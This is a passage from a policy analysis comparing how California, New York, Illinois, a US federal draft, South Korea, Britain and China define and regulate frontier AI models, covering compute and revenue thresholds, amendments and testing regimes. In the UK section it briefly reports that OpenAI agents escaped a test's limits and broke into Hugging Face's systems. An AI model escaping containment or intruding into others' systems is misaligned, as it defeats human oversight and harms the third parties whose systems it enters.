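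One of the bill's findings stated that the compute threshold captured only "highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars." The Assembly committee nevertheless added a $100 million revenue test at its July hearing. It cited the report Newsom had commissioned, which advised using compute, if at all, as an easy initial filter for companies that might deserve closer scrutiny. The committee wanted to spare start-ups, and noted that the AI developer Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure in its own transparency proposal.

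This reasoning has a weakness, because the report criticized compute as a poor guide to risk, and a company's revenue reveals even less about what its model can do. The report also warned against developer-level thresholds because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, and it gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

The Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted that warning to the legislature and argued that SB 53 should "focus on model risk, not developer size." Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones or more so. But removing the revenue test would bring few such models under the law, because it excludes models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, whatever their developers earn. The report's other objection to size tests, that they catch big companies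 in unrelated industries that are only exploring AI, matters less here because very few of those companies would train a model with that much compute.

Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens. That is a good argument for exempting companies that have never approached the threshold, but a weaker one for reducing the duties of companies in the lower tier, which have already trained, or are training, a model above 10^26 operations. A better argument for reducing their duties is that they may not be able to afford the paperwork, though a company that can pay for such a training run can probably also pay for a risk assessment.

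By early September, legislators had raised the figure to $500 million and added affiliates' revenue to the test, whereas the July amendment had counted only the developer's own. A large company can therefore no longer avoid the upper tier by housing its AI work in a subsidiary with little revenue. In a second analysis, prepared for a hearing on September 11, the Assembly committee presents the higher figure as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents but does not explain why it chose that amount.

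The same round of amendments created the lower tier. Under the July amendment, a company with revenue of $100 million or less would have had no obligations, even if it had trained a model above the 10^26 compute threshold. The September text gave such companies basic duties and kept the demanding ones for developers with more resources. Between July and September, a company with revenue of $50 million gained obligations, while one with $300 million lost some.

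Legislators also dropped a proposed power for the Attorney General to change who is covered. The July 8 version would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from January 2027, but the new definition could include only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to propose legislation.

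Supporters saw this power as a way to follow the report's advice that officials be able to update thresholds and even replace the metric. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to giving an office without technical expertise "unfettered" authority over the law's scope, and argued that the legislature should make major policy decisions itself. In the final version, the California Department of Technology makes annual recommendations, but only the legislature can change the definitions.

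### The annual review

Section 22757.14 requires the department to report by January 1, 2027, and every year after, on whether and how to update three definitions. "Frontier model" should cover foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover developers at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover those with ample resources. The review therefore concerns who must comply, but it does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines the harms they must consider.

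In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick expects more models to cross 10^26 as computing advances and investment continues, and presents the review as a way to keep the law's scope up to date. That will happen only if the legislature acts on the advice. Otherwise, California's fixed threshold will become outdated in the same way as the EU's.

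The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out what the department must take into account. Three of the criteria concern how well a definition works in practice:

- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that they will be covered
- how simple it is to determine who and what is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because outsiders have to estimate it. SB 53 does not require developers to publish their training compute or to notify the state when they cross the threshold. Revenue is easy to check for a company that publishes audited accounts but hard for a private one. It is also less predictable than compute, since a company starting a long training run may not know how much its corporate group will earn before the model is ready.

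A capability test would do worse on the first criterion because it can't be run until a model is trained. In its September analysis, the Assembly committee still expected that the department could recommend criteria based on capabilities. The statute permits this because it calls for early and simple determinations only "if possible." Still, the criteria favor keeping some measure of compute, perhaps with a different threshold or as part of a combined test.

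The department must also consider stakeholders' views and similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must go further and align its recommendation with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. The EU's 10^25 threshold is part of a foreign law and may not count as an international standard, although the committee's analysis suggests that the department should look at other jurisdictions too. Trump's June 2026 order contains no definition of its own, so it gives the department little to align with.

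The department accepted public comments on the three definitions until June 1, 2026. In August, the state's register of agency reports still showed the first report as due on January 1, 2027, with nothing filed (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). Two later California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405 of September 2026, may amend the 2025 definitions.

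## New York and the spread of California's definition

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law more than three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The New York law defined frontier models by training cost as well as compute. In March 2026 the state replaced that definition with California's, and in July Illinois enacted almost the same wording.

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to Open States, a site that tracks state legislation, the Senate passed it on June 12, 2025, and it reached Governor Kathy Hochul on December 9. She signed it on December 19 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). Commentaries often mix up three versions: the bill as first printed in March 2025, the act signed in December, and the amended act of March 2026, which is the current law.

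### Defining a model by its price

The December text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined two kinds of frontier model. One was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The other was a model distilled from one of these at a compute cost above $5 million. All the duties applied to a "large developer," a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

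New York's original definition probably came from California too. Its two tests, 10^26 operations and $100 million, were also in the final version of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

The act defined compute cost as the cost of the compute used in a model's final training run, at the average published US price of cloud compute when training began. Developers could leave out experiments and abandoned runs. They assessed the cost themselves and only had to do so reasonably. A final run of 40 million chip-hours would cost $96 million at an average price of $2.40 per chip-hour, leaving the model outside the definition. At $2.60, the run would cost $104 million and the model would be covered. A developer that owned its chips still had to use market prices, so it could not lower the figure by running a cheap data center.

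The commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act* called this definition "as clear and generous as one could hope" and expected the $100 million test to reach only a handful of frontier labs. Because the test was set in dollars, the compute needed to meet it rose as prices fell, which kept the definition from expanding. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that price, a model needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million, and if the price per operation halved, it would need about 2.9 × 10^26. The Institute for Law & AI estimated that 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million, in which case the cost test would have made no difference until compute became cheaper.

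The $5 million test was meant to cover small models that had acquired a large model's abilities through distillation, while exempting cheap experiments. At Heim and Koessler's rate, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so a model could qualify with less than a tenth of the compute that the main definition required. A small model distilled with 10^24 operations would have cost about $700,000 and would not have been covered.

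The act defined distillation as a supervised learning technique in which a larger model, or its output, helps train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities." It did not specify how similar the two models had to be, so a developer could not always determine by calculation alone whether a model qualified. The distillation clause covered only models distilled from a model in the first category, so a model distilled from another distilled model was apparently outside it.

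The $100 million total determined which companies had duties. Any company that had trained a model in the first category had already passed it, because that one model cost more than $100 million. The total therefore mattered only for companies that had trained nothing but distilled models. A company that spent $20 million distilling someone else's model had produced a frontier model but had no duties under the act. In practice, the distillation clause mainly added the smaller models of companies that the act already covered because of their largest ones. The AI Alliance's *RAISE Act Campaign*, which opposed the bill, left out the $100 million total when it described the act as binding developers who spend more than $5 million on a frontier model or a distilled one.

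In the bill's first print, the March 2025 version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the $5 million figure was part of the test for a large developer, and every model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model, however little it cost. Legislators later moved the figure into the definition of a frontier model so that large developers would not have to apply the act to their cheapest distilled models.

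Legislators also removed the bill's main means of checking developers' figures. The first print required large developers to send the attorney general their total compute cost and an independent audit every year. It also capped fines at 5% of that cost for a first violation and 15% for later ones. The act that Hochul signed required neither the cost report nor the audit, and it capped fines at $10 million and $30 million instead. The attorney general could look up cloud prices but would have needed an investigation or a cooperative developer to learn how many chip-hours a training run had used.

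### The amendment of March 2026

Hochul signed the December act on the understanding that legislators would change it, a procedure known as a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) explains that the governor signs the original bill in return for changes she has demanded, and legislative leaders then introduce a second bill to make them. No formal rule requires the legislature to make the agreed changes, but no legislature has yet refused. Hochul has used the procedure more than any of her predecessors, on about one bill in seven.

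Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* reports that the governor set out her concerns in a memo when she signed the act, and that she signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. Cooley's account of the "original" act includes annual audits and a section protecting whistleblowers, which were in the first print of the bill but not in the act she signed.

The amending bill, S8828, repealed the whole article containing New York's definitions and replaced it with a new one. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations and its $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers. Cooley describes the definition of a frontier model as "lifted nearly verbatim" from California's.

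The December act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, about a week before Hochul signed the amendment, so it may have been in force briefly. The amendment, S8828, moved the effective date to January 1, 2027.

Dropping the cost test made the definition of a frontier model slightly broader. At Heim and Koessler's rate, training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would cost $84 million. The December definition excluded such a model, but the amended one includes it, so even a developer with little revenue would have at least the basic duties.

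In other respects the amendment made the law narrower:

- A model distilled from a frontier model no longer counts unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.
- A company that spends $300 million on training compute but earns only $200 million a year now has only the basic duties. Under the December act it would have had all of them.
- A company that buys all the rights to a frontier model no longer takes on the developer's duties through the purchase. The December act transferred them to the buyer, whereas the amended text looks only at who trained the model.

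The amendment also removed a ban on deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The new text uses California's concept of catastrophic risk instead and, like SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure.

One obvious attraction for the governor was that companies would not face two sets of definitions. Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, expects the closer fit to make compliance easier for large developers that operate in several states. Opponents had warned that New York would lose AI jobs and investment under the bill. That argument is harder to make against a law that largely repeats one already in force in California. The legislature faced a possible veto if it refused. It kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports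 and gained a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules.

New York could have kept its own clause on distilled models when it adopted California's definition. But any addition would have given companies something else to check for New York alone, which would have defeated the purpose of copying the text.

### Differences that remain

The two states define the model and the developer identically, but their laws do not cover exactly the same conduct. New York's act covers a frontier model only if it is "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. If a company trained a model in Texas and used it only there, New York's act would not apply. SB 53 has no such clause, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside the state, so the practical difference may be small.

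New York also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. SB 53 has no comparable exemption. The exemption matters little now because few universities could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, but it will matter more if compute keeps getting cheaper and the threshold stays the same.

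The deadlines for reporting incidents differ more. New York gives a frontier developer 72 hours from when it determines, or learns enough to reasonably believe, that a critical safety incident has occurred, while California allows 15 days. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York kept its short deadline but now applies it to fewer events. Under the December act, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The amended act counts weight theft as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

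A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company, its offices, certain owners and three contacts. The company must renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the program's costs. The new office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which will show which companies accept that they are large frontier developers but will not identify their frontier models. California does not require companies to declare to the state that they are large frontier developers.

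The two definitions could eventually diverge because the office can adopt regulations to implement the act, whereas no California agency can do this for SB 53. The threshold of 10^26 is in the statute, so the office presumably cannot change it, but it might decide how to count a restarted training run or compute used for synthetic data. If a California court read the same words differently, a model close to the threshold would be a frontier model in only one of the two states.

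### Illinois

Illinois enacted its own version, SB 315, with very little opposition. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate on May 21, 2026 and 110 to 0 in the House six days later, and lists no House amendments. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's act.

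The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's definition of a frontier model and the same $500 million revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to California's and New York's.

Illinois defines a frontier developer slightly differently. In California and New York, a developer that has started training qualifies if it *intends* to use enough compute to cross the threshold. The Illinois definition, without reference to intent, covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model using computing power" that meets the specification.

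This change could matter in two situations. In the first, a company starts a training run that it expects to reach 2 × 10^26 operations. In California and New York, it is a frontier developer from the first day. In Illinois, it could argue that it has no frontier model until training passes 10^26 operations, although the word "initiates" would then have little effect. In the second, a company uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune another firm's frontier model. The California and New York laws count only the company's own compute, so they don't cover it. The Illinois text could mean the model's total compute, including the original run, in which case the law would cover the company. Morrison Foerster and Davis Wright Tremaine both present SB 315 as similar to the two earlier laws, so legislators may have meant only to simplify the sentence.

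Other passages show how closely the drafters worked from existing texts. California requires a large developer to publish how it "approaches" a list of safety tasks, and New York requires it to publish how it "handles" them. Gluck thinks the difference may have no practical effect. Illinois uses California's verb for this duty but takes its disclosure statements from New York. New York's penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement refers to a "large frontier model," and Illinois repeats the phrase in its version of the penalty. Neither law defines the term.

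Illinois copied the definitions more closely than the duties. From January 1, 2028, it requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does. The duty to publish a safety framework also begins on that date, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. Illinois protects whistleblowers, as California does, and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, as New York does.

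### The federal draft and South Korea

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported the next day that they had not formally introduced it in Congress. In July, Bullock was still arguing over how to fix the draft in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

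According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft keeps the 10^26 threshold and largely follows the states' definition of a large frontier developer. But it would count a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. In the three states, a start-up with no revenue has to publish basic facts and report incidents once it trains a frontier model. Under the draft, it would have to do neither, even if it had raised billions of dollars from investors.

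The draft's concept of catastrophic risk is broader than the states'. It does not require the deaths or losses to come from a single incident, so a developer might have to consider many smaller harms that add up to a very large one.

| | New York, December 2025 | New York, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
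| Cost test for the model | Above $100 million, or $5 million if distilled | None | None | None reported |
| Who has any duties | Developers that spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million |
| Who has the heavier duties | The same developers | Those with group revenue above $500 million | Those with group revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, defined much as in the states |
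| Normal deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | Within a year of enactment, then every six months |

The draft would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this preemption clause to most affect the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Congress would adopt most of the states' definition while blocking enforcement of much of the legislation that contains it. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks its preemption clause, as written, would make it do more harm than good.

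South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, leaves the compute threshold for certain safety duties to an enforcement decree. The decree reportedly uses the same figure as California, 10^26 operations, but combines it with further conditions. If a system has to meet all of them, a model that counts as a frontier model in California could fall outside the Korean duties. Because the figure is in a decree, the Korean government could also change it without asking parliament to amend the act, whereas the American states would have to amend their statutes.

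### Why the American definitions converged

The laws apply to the same few companies. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among those that SB 315 is likely to affect, and the same companies are obvious candidates for regulation in New York and California. A company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations usually wants customers in all three states. If New York had kept its own definition, the list of regulated companies would have changed little, but each company would have had to check whether it was covered under two definitions.

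Timing also helped California's definition spread. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, no state had enacted a frontier law it could copy. By the time Hochul had to decide on the bill, in December, California's law had been enacted and was about to take effect. She could ask for a text that another legislature had already negotiated with the industry, and New York's legislators could accept it without reopening every definition. Illinois then had two enacted laws to work from.

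The prospect of federal preemption gave the states another reason to agree. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but the idea survived, and by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override such laws. Supporters of preemption argue that companies need uniform rules, and Obernolte and Trahan defended their draft partly on the ground that it would increase uniformity. States with matching definitions can answer that much of this uniformity already exists. They can also hope that Congress will copy their text if it legislates, as the draft largely does. It is less certain that this motive drove New York, since a wish to spare companies needless work would have led to the same text.

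The states agreed much more readily on which companies to regulate than on what to require of them. Their laws still differ on audits, incident-reporting deadlines and whistleblower protections, but companies can comply with all three laws by following the strictest rule on each.

The shared definition also excludes the same models in all three states, including small ones distilled from frontier models. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly acknowledged part of this problem in its findings, which state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed. Each state would have to pass that legislation separately, and the first to do so would give up the uniformity that made the common definition attractive.

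## The United Kingdom: testing frontier models without defining them in law

Britain has a public body that tests frontier models, often before their release, but no statute that defines them. The government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The Institute uses its own judgment to choose which models to test and depends on their developers for access. Ministers from both main parties have accepted that the developers of the most powerful models may need binding rules, but by late November 2026 the government had not introduced a bill.

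### A description written for a summit

The working description dates from October 2023, shortly before the government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, described frontier AI as general-purpose models that are good at many different kinds of task and whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models of the day. An annex, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, called this the government's "chosen definition," but neither document was a statement of government policy.

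Under this description, a model has to meet two conditions. The first is breadth, which excludes powerful but specialized systems such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. The second is capability relative to other models, worded much like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities. But the EU added a compute threshold, a duty to notify and a power to designate models, while the British paper left readers to judge how many models count as "the most advanced" and whether a new model has to match them on every task or only on some. This ambiguity mattered little in 2023, because the description only set the scope of a summit.

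Later documents changed the wording without making it more precise. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), published by DSIT, the department then responsible for AI, referred to the summit definition in the past tense. For its own proposals it used "highly capable general-purpose AI", defined as foundation models that pass the same two tests. It put equally capable models with a narrow field, such as biology, and AI agents in categories of their own. The department described the companies it had in mind as organizations that "invest large amounts of resource" in building the most capable foundation models. This resembles the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but does not specify an amount.

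The Institute's own remit is wider because it tests "advanced AI systems," which include narrow models that could cause harm in a specific domain, such as the biological models that California's law probably leaves out.

Since 2024, Labour ministers have mostly spoken of "the most powerful AI models." They have not said how to measure power, or how far behind the most powerful one a model can be and still count.

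### The promised bill

The Conservative government conceded in February 2024 that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, but said it would legislate only once it was confident that this was right. Labour went further in its manifesto for that summer's election, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models," according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The regulation would apply to companies, identified by the models they were developing.

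Once in office, Labour was more cautious. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's plans for a session of Parliament, it promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation." Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026) reports that people expected a draft bill at the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025, but that neither had appeared by March 2026. Companies therefore never saw how the government would have defined the most powerful models.

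Pressure to legislate grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 4, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The government's update on AI policy three days later listed no frontier AI bill. On September 14, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill. When another committee chair asked about regulation, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), replied that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration."

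In a speech on October 12, he went a little further, saying the government would legislate "wherever necessary." It would also look at amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, so that serious AI incidents and near misses could be identified and reported. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, who said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers."

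In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, the first being the lack of defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. At the end of the month, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point." According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, he proposed four safeguards, including a requirement that developers report incidents, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI. He presented the safeguards mainly as the basis for an international agreement in late 2027.

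The critics agree that Britain needs legislation, but they want different laws. The human rights committee is concerned with threats to rights from AI systems in general. In a Lords debate in June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one speaker wanted statutory principles, AI officers in businesses and labels to protect creative work. Such a law would not need to single out frontier models.

One bill before Parliament in autumn 2026 defined superintelligence, a more extreme category than frontier models. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September as a private member's bill, meaning one without government sponsorship. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can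 "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. The bill would ban such systems and let the government monitor and restrict their "precursors."

This defines a system by the harm it could do, without reference to compute or other models, so better algorithms would not make the definition obsolete. But a developer could hardly confirm that its system met the definition until it was already dangerous, so in practice the bill would depend on how officials identified precursors. Today's frontier models might be precursors without being superintelligent. The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate, on November 13, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said it was unlikely to get much further without government support.

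### How the Institute chooses models

The AI Safety Institute (2024) said in February of that year that it could not test every model, so it chose among them by considering how accessible each was likely to be and estimating the risk that it had harmful capabilities. The institute based these estimates on inputs such as training compute, which it called proxies, and said it meant to develop more rigorous estimates. Its first priorities for testing included help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, the ability to act autonomously, and the strength of a model's safeguards.

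The Institute therefore treats compute as one piece of evidence among several and sets no compute cutoff. It could put a small distilled model near the top of its list if the parent model was good at cyberattacks and the developer planned to let anyone download the distilled model.

The emphasis on accessibility probably has the opposite effect on models that a company uses only internally. Unlike California, Britain does not require developers to report on internal use, so the Institute may not know such a model exists unless the developer mentions it.

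In 2026, the AI Security Institute evaluated the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reported that they were among the strongest it had tested. The choice fits the published criteria, because the model came from a leading developer that sells widely and the test concerned one of the original priorities. The Institute could select the model without establishing whether OpenAI had used more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations to train it.

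The Institute can select an American model, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test it before release, and the US government can prevent that cooperation. Narayan announced in October that the Institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Trump administration had previously blocked access for testing bodies outside the US, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the new evaluations followed work with both the developers and the US government.

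### When a developer declines

The Institute is part of a government department and has no statutory power to demand a model. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the Institute was not a regulator, that companies would share information voluntarily, and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. Its access began with promises made before the Bletchley summit, when Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic agreed to let it test their latest models ahead of release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*.

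A developer that declines testing faces no legal penalty and can release its model anyway. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported in 2024 that the Institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* reported that the chair of the committee that raised the matter wanted the next government to name developers that did not submit their models. But the Institute would not then say which models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. If a model was missing from its results, outsiders could not tell whether the company had refused or the Institute had never asked.

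Access has since improved. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that in August 2026 Narayan said Britain was the only country outside the US with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. His claim did not extend to Chinese developers. Many of them publish their models' weights, so the Institute can download and test those models without permission, but by then anyone else can download them too, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

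Even a developer that cooperates does not have to act on the results. In his October speech, Narayan urged companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no power to forbid its release.

### Reasons for delay, and the replies

The Conservative government waited to legislate mainly because the risks were uncertain. It argued that if Parliament acted before officials understood them, the country could lose some of the benefits of AI and find it harder to adapt to new dangers. The Institute's findings give this argument some support. The length of the cyber tasks that frontier models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has become faster. A statute that set a fixed level of cyber capability might be out of date within a year.

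The same finding also makes waiting more dangerous. The Computer Weekly column calls the choice between innovation and regulation a false one and cites Britain's regulatory "sandbox" for financial technology, which just under a hundred jurisdictions have copied. The sandbox is good evidence that regulation can help an industry, but it does not show lawmakers how to define frontier models. To address the worry about obsolescence more directly, they could let a regulator update the definition.

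Labour ministers have relied more on the argument that government should regulate AI where people use it. Asked in July 2025 whether the Institute would get statutory powers, Clark replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In a May 2026 Commons exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister repeated the argument and added that the Institute's voluntary testing came on top of binding rules. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds answered that such testing had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualized images.

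Dodds's example shows that testing without a power to intervene can fail, but it does less to support a law about frontier models, because less capable models can also produce such images. The Hugging Face incident is a harder case for ministers to answer, because the agents did their damage during a test, before OpenAI had supplied anything to a user. Rules on use would have come too late. The business committee therefore wants safeguards to apply during development. It also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

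The British approach works well for choosing which models to test. Officials can respond to a new kind of model in weeks, and they can examine a dangerous model that was cheap to train and that a compute threshold would miss. Developers also have no reason to stop training just below a threshold. Mistakes also do little harm. If the Institute overlooks a mediocre model that turns out to be dangerous, it can test that model the following month, and if it picks a harmless one, the developer loses some staff time.

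The approach offers much less to anyone who needs a legal answer. Suppose OpenAI wanted a foreign regulator to accept the Institute's work on GPT-5.5 in place of the regulator's own assessment. The Institute gives developers feedback without guaranteeing its accuracy, keeps the details of its methods confidential and does not certify any system as safe. The regulator could treat the findings as useful evidence. But it could not rely on GPT-5.5's legal classification in Britain, because British law does not define a class of frontier models, and OpenAI could not point to a British duty that it had fulfilled.

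Mandatory incident reporting could force the government to define "frontier." Infosecurity Magazine notes that the scheme's success would depend partly on what the term covers. Polo suspects that the duty to report may fall only on operators of essential services that suffer an incident. In that case Parliament could avoid defining the term, since the law would apply to hospitals or power companies whichever model was involved. If AI companies had to report, Parliament would need to specify which ones.

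The business committee's proposals suggest one way to do this. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, they would place duties on the developers of "designated high-risk systems" and create a regulator, separate from the Institute, with powers to delay or prohibit deployment. Officials could continue to choose models by judgment, using technical evidence from the Institute, and each designation would create a legal status that other governments could identify. However, developers could not calculate in advance whether a planned model would be covered, as they can under a compute threshold.

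## China: filing and registration of services offered to the public

China, unlike Britain, requires some companies to pass a government check before they launch an AI product. The requirement covers services that are offered to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion, regardless of how much compute went into the underlying model. In October 2026 the government proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations, but only for exports of AI technology.

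### Which services the rules cover

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and several ministries issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, effective August 15. In the English version from the law firm Sidley (2023), Article 2 applies the Measures to services that use generative AI to produce content, such as text, images, audio or video, for the public in China.

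The Measures do not cover research and development or tools that an organization uses internally. As Article 2 is worded, they also would not cover a Chinese company that offered its model only to customers abroad. But a company can be a provider without having its own app, because the national standard for these services also counts anyone who supplies generated content to the public through a programming interface.

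Every service covered by the Measures must follow rules on security, data protection and content, including a duty to respect "core socialist values." Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must also complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government before it opens to the public (Hogue-Spears, 2026, *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*).

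The phrase is older than the Measures. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI rules from the law firm Han Kun, traces it through the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which cover news feeds, short videos and search rankings, and the 2023 rules on synthetic media. The phrase suits a regulator concerned with how ideas spread. It sets no minimum number of users or level of capability, which leaves officials a lot of discretion. A general chatbot is an obvious candidate for filing because anyone can ask it about politics, while a program that only drafts engine parts probably is not.

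### One chatbot's way through filing

A Beijing start-up that has trained its own model and wants to open a chatbot to the public starts with the city's cyberspace office, because providers complete the procedure through local authorities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The filing is complete only at the national level, with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

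The start-up has to provide evidence about its data, model and safeguards. Hogue-Spears lists training-data sources, algorithm mechanisms and safety controls among the information that regulators already collect. For the security assessment, the start-up can follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), describes the standard as supporting "filing and registration management, testing, and evaluation." Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the organizations that helped draft the standard. It is formally a recommendation, but China Briefing (2026) notes that regulators often use such standards to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding rules.

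The standard tells assessors what to test and how many examples they need:

| What the assessor tests | Minimum material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | A bank of 2,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
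| Refusal of improper questions | A bank of 500 questions | 95% refused |
| Willingness to answer proper questions | A bank of 500 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last two pass marks come from Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor, which reports that assessors draw 300 questions from each bank.

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of socialist core values, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism or spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination. Twelve concern commercial wrongs and the rights of other people, including copyright, privacy and reputation. The remaining two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

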